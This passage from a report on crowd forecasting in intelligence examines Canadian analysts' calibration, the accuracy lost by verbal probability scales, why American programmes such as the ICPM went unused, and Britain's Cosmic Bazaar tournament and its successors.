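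Most of the remaining calibration error came from the analysts' caution. Events they judged likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they judged unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this with the extremizing formula that the GJP applied to its averages, setting a at 2.2. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it, so it might work less well on new ones.

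The study left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, and roughly 16% of forecasts because they used words such as "could" without a number. When Mandel and Barnes added the ambiguous cases back with partial scores, the average score rose to 0.090. Treating the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still very good.

The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 does not establish that they forecast better than the American market, the ICPM, which scored 0.188. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, pointed out that the Canadians had answered many questions almost perfectly, with scores of 0 or 0.01 more than half the time, which suggests that many were easy. Experts had rated the difficulty only after the outcomes were known. Some 96% of the forecasts also looked less than a year ahead, and the GJP's best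 teams had similar scores over similar periods. The Canadian results therefore show that conventional analysis can be accurate, but not whether it is better or worse than a good crowd.

### What verbal categories cost

The Canadian unit was unusual in using numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, estimated how much accuracy analysts lose by using phrases instead. They took 888,328 GJP forecasts by 1,832 people and rounded each to the midpoint of a verbal category. Under the current American scale, for example, "even chance" covers 45% to 55%, so a forecast of 53% became 50%. They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding:

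| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven current American phrases | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two, such as "we assess" or its absence | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Using the official phrases makes most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Their average score of 0.153 worsens by 0.7%, or about 0.001. The percentage losses for superforecasters are huge partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 98% to an event that happens, she scores 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 83%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, raises the score to 0.028, which is 70 times as high but still low. The loss matters most when a decision depends on the difference between a 2% risk and a 17% risk.

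These figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost in practice when probabilities are expressed in words. Friedman and colleagues assumed that everyone reads a phrase as the middle of its official range, but the analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study sometimes inferred very different probabilities from the same report.

Britain's Probability Yardstick is a similar scale that ties set phrases to ranges of probability. The 0.7% figure does not apply to it exactly, because the loss depends on the number of ranges and their boundaries, and Friedman and colleagues tested only American scales. A shared scale can reduce misreading if readers know the ranges, but it can't recover the precision lost when an analyst rounds an estimate to a range. Cosmic Bazaar avoids both problems by having participants enter a number, which the organisers can score without interpreting a phrase.

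## How forecasts reached decisions in America and Britain

American intelligence analysts hardly ever used the ICPM's forecasts. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market over its life, or one to two a year. ACE's polling methods had no more effect. The agencies used the Good Judgment Project's training material with their analysts, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include a poll's results in a finished report.

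The market never found a permanent owner either. IARPA's job is to develop new methods, so another office had to take over the market once it worked. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the American intelligence agencies, took it on for a time, then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their remit, and the funding ran out in 2020. Ciocca and colleagues link such failures to what American defence officials call "the valley of death", the gap between when research funders stop paying for a technology and when its intended users consider it ready.

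### Why analysts ignored the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. Half had spent at least 12 years in government, in posts that ranged from regional analyst to ambassador. The researchers sorted their answers under five explanations taken from earlier scholarship, and one person's answer could support several:

| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
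|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Using the forecasts did nothing for an analyst's career, and no office had the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a numerical probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and policymakers did not know the platforms' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
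| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

Some interviewees thought the forecasts threatened people's standing. A crowd forecast can give a junior analyst's opinion as much weight as a senior one's, and it leaves a record of who was wrong. Others had never taken the platforms seriously. One former user of intelligence tools said he had assumed the platforms were for bored colleagues without "an actual job".

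Many of those who blamed a lack of interest thought a powerful sponsor could fix it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast, or if forecasts appeared in the President's Daily Brief, analysts would have a reason to use them. About 60% of interviewees wanted to go further and require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected such a rule to produce box-ticking and resentment.

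The percentages are only a rough guide. The differences between the top three explanations are not statistically significant. Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through existing connections with forecasting projects, so the group probably liked forecasting more than most officials do. The main question also asked how new forecasting projects could become permanent, and the researchers treated the answers as explanations of why earlier ones had failed. An interviewee might recommend a powerful sponsor for the next project without believing that the last one failed because it lacked one. Samotin and colleagues point out that interviewees might have complained more about difficulty of use if more of them had used the platforms.

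The report by Ciocca and colleagues also draws on 25 interviews, but it doesn't provide independent support. The two papers share an author, and at least one answer appears in both almost word for word.

Ignorance of the evidence can explain only part of the failure. The ICPM ran for five years after Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* came out in 2015, but it never found a permanent owner. One interviewee did suggest that the agencies had tried crowd forecasting too early, before the book made it widely known.

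### Precise questions and useful ones

Forecasting questions have to be scorable, but policymakers ask broader ones, such as what Russia wants. Tetlock calls this tension the "rigour-relevance trade-off". One American interviewee complained that the platforms aimed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said most important decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which fine differences in probability did influence national security professionals, though experiments can't show how often such differences matter in government.

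Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA in 2021, described a possible solution to The Economist. If a minister wants to know whether China is becoming more aggressive, forecasters can estimate the chance that it will seize an island in the South China Sea by a certain date, first assuming that it is becoming more aggressive and then assuming that it is not. Whether China seizes the island then helps to answer the minister's question.

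Suppose, using invented figures, that the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. The forecasters put the chance of a seizure by a given date at 30% if it is and 5% if it isn't. Because a seizure is six times as likely in the first case, the minister should raise her estimate to 86% if one happens. If the date passes without one, she should lower it to 42%. That is a small change, which is why the method uses clusters of questions about different signs.

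The method still leaves some vagueness, because someone would have to decide whether China had become more aggressive before checking the 30% and the 5%. Foretell, a public forecasting project at Georgetown University, was using question clusters in 2021, but The Economist reported that it was not yet clear whether they would work.

Policymakers also want to know the reasons for a forecast. Rieber said that someone who had expected a 30% chance of war needs to know why the forecasters say 70%. One interviewee said that neither the ICPM nor ACE systematically summarised the reasoning behind its forecasts.

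### What Britain built

A year after Cosmic Bazaar opened, The Economist reported that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 of them took part regularly. At any time, 30 to 40 questions were live, on subjects as varied as Arctic sea ice and covid-19 infections. Because the site was unclassified, forecasters could log in from home or abroad. Cultivate Labs, an American company, wrote the software.

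Participants in Cosmic Bazaar are anonymous, so a junior data scientist can challenge an ambassador's forecast without worrying about rank. They can comment on questions, upvote comments and attend seminars by experts. The best forecasters win virtual badges and branded notebooks. Charlie Edwards, who trained British intelligence analysts, told The Economist that a high score was a "badge of honour" for people whose successes usually stay secret.

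The organisers wanted to find reliable forecasters whom the government could consult in a crisis. Edwards called the top 20 or so "incredibly accurate", but The Economist gave no scores for them. He was also not a neutral judge, since the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* names him as director of the office that runs the tournament.

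Another aim was to bring in people from outside Britain's fairly small pool of full-time analysts and to catch risks that those analysts might miss. Officials told The Economist that covid-19 was taking so much attention that slower or more distant problems could go unnoticed. In October 2020 Cosmic Bazaar posted a question about Mozambique. The answers suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than people had thought, which led others to look at it more closely. The forecasters turned out to be right.

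The Mozambique question is the clearest public example of a Cosmic Bazaar forecast affecting what officials did. The Economist did not give the question's wording, the probability or the names of the teams that took a closer look, and it described no decision that changed as a result. One success is also weak evidence of accuracy when the site has dozens of questions open at once. Still, the example shows that a forecast can help analysts decide where to look, even if no finished report cites it. The Economist also reported that the tournament's insights were "trickling into" policy teams working on covid-19 and counter-terrorism, but again gave no examples of decisions.

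### How much people used it

According to Ciocca and colleagues, participants in Cosmic Bazaar had made 19,000 forecasts by November 2021, which means they made about 1,300 a month after April, up from about 800 a month in the first year. The tournament's American partner, INFER, reported 2,000 forecasters in February 2023 but gave no newer total for forecasts.

In the year to April 2021, the average Cosmic Bazaar participant made about eight forecasts. The average ICPM trader made 44, but that figure comes from a January 2018 presentation and covers up to eight years of trading. Over eight years, the ICPM's total of 190,000 forecasts is about 24,000 a year. That is more than twice Cosmic Bazaar's first-year total, but the ICPM had more than three times as many participants.

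The averages also don't show how unevenly people took part. If the 200 regulars had made every forecast on Cosmic Bazaar in its first year, they would have averaged about 50 each. Market and poll totals measure different things, because people can trade on price movements alone.

### British choices and American experience

The Economist named ACE as an inspiration for Cosmic Bazaar but quoted no British official on how American experience had shaped any particular feature. Several features seem closely suited to problems in the American programmes, but it is an inference that those problems shaped them.

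Cosmic Bazaar's use of a poll rather than a market is the design choice easiest to connect with the American research. By 2020 the GJP's researchers had published evidence that polls could match or beat markets, and polls are simpler to use. But difficulty of use was one of the least common explanations for the ICPM's failure, so a poll would not have solved that market's main problems.

Putting the tournament on an unclassified site made it easier to recruit people across government and to admit allies. The ICPM did not include allies. All the Americans whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed supported inviting them, and nine suggested the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Of the 18 who gave an opinion on classification, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both and three wanted only a classified one.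 These answers support the British design, but they can't have influenced it, because the interviews began more than a year after Cosmic Bazaar opened. However, participants on an unclassified site cannot use secret intelligence, and hostile outsiders may find it easier to manipulate the forecasts.

The ICPM lacked an owner, and placing Cosmic Bazaar within PHIA seems to address that problem. PHIA also trains analysts, so it can both collect forecasts and teach analysts to use them. But an American standards office helped to found the ICPM, so the backing of such an office was not enough to keep a forecasting programme running. PHIA may have been more committed, since the Joint Intelligence Organisation lists "crowd forecasting initiatives" among the projects that PHIA leads across government.

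Some American interviewees described a fear of public failure. *Keeping Score*, a 2021 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, compared established analysts' fear of forecasting platforms to a factory worker's fear of a new robot. Anonymity may have eased the fear of public failure, since anonymous participants have less to lose from a bad forecast. But it does not give the people who write reports a reason to cite the crowd's forecasts.

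### Perry World House's praise

In 2022, Ciocca and colleagues, writing for Perry World House, described Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. They praised its "amazing results" in attracting users across government and argued that its varied participants probably made its forecasts more accurate. They also wrote that it showed how accurate such predictions tend to be, but they gave no accuracy scores. They had no information about the participants beyond the range of departments and countries represented.

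Participation is a poor measure of a forecasting programme's success. Thousands of people took part in the ICPM, partly because they enjoyed it, according to one American interviewee, but almost nobody used the results. Judging whether Britain did better would require knowing how often reports cited Cosmic Bazaar, how its scores compared with a simple benchmark, and whether it changed any decisions. *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an Arc Digital article by a former intelligence officer, says that the tournament's results are not public and that it was probably too early to assess its impact.

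### The exchange with INFER

The National Intelligence Council returned to crowd forecasting in 2021, when it announced plans for a new platform. The first part, INFER-Public, opened in February 2022 as the successor to Foretell. The University of Maryland's intelligence laboratory ran it with Cultivate Labs, the company behind Cosmic Bazaar's software. Researchers, students and other members of the public could take part. The organisers planned two more platforms that year for people in the civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

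On 21 February 2023, INFER announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would post identical questions on biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. Each crowd would give probabilities and reasons on its own site, and the organisers would compare the trends, looking for disagreements and early warnings. The design was promising because both sites ran polls. Comparisons of the GJP with the ICPM had been more complicated because they set a poll against a market.

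INFER's page for the exchange, which closed on 1 January 2024, ranks individual INFER users but gives no score for the British participants or for either crowd as a whole, so it can't be used to compare the two crowds. None of the top 20 users had forecast on more than six questions, which would be too few to show which crowd was better even if those scores were available.

### Cosmic Bazaar since 2023

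The Cabinet Office paid Cultivate Labs £150,050 to host an online platform and provide analytics from April 2022 to March 2023, without a competitive tender (Cabinet Office, 2022). The contract notice does not mention Cosmic Bazaar, but the supplier and dates fit the tournament. If the contract was for Cosmic Bazaar, the software cost about £75 a year for each of its 2,000 forecasters, excluding staff costs.

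On 23 August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) invited suppliers to express interest by 22 September in providing an "off-the-shelf" crowd forecasting platform for high-priority questions in analysis and assessment. It may have been replacing Cosmic Bazaar's software, seeking competition for an expiring contract or planning something new. An undated job advertisement from the Joint Intelligence Organisation lists crowd forecasting among the projects the successful candidate would oversee.

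The August 2024 notice is the last dated public record of British government crowd forecasting, and the INFER exchange is the last that mentions Cosmic Bazaar by name. It is unclear whether the tournament was still running at the end of 2026.

### American plans since 2025

INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, part of the American research organisation RAND. It still has a public platform. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, an interview with one of its top forecasters, describes plans to recruit and train forecasters among RAND's own staff.

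In *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for the administration that took office in 2025, Turan, Hickman and Barrett urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. They argued that IARPA's tournaments had favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over those that mattered to policymakers. They wanted officials from bodies such as the National Security Council to help write the questions. Forecasts would then go into regular briefings, and a review would examine whether they had influenced decisions. Such a review would provide the kind of evidence that is missing for Cosmic Bazaar. They explained less clearly why busy officials would take part, although they blamed internal politics for earlier failures.

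*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a May 2026 RAND paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, suggested fitting forecasting into techniques analysts already use, such as scenario planning and "red team" exercises, in which analysts take an adversary's point of view. This might avoid some of the resistance the ICPM met, because analysts would not have to defer to a separate crowd. But it would not by itself create a large pool of forecasters or give anyone the job of combining their answers.

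On average, the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed saw a 74% chance that the American government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within "five to ten years".
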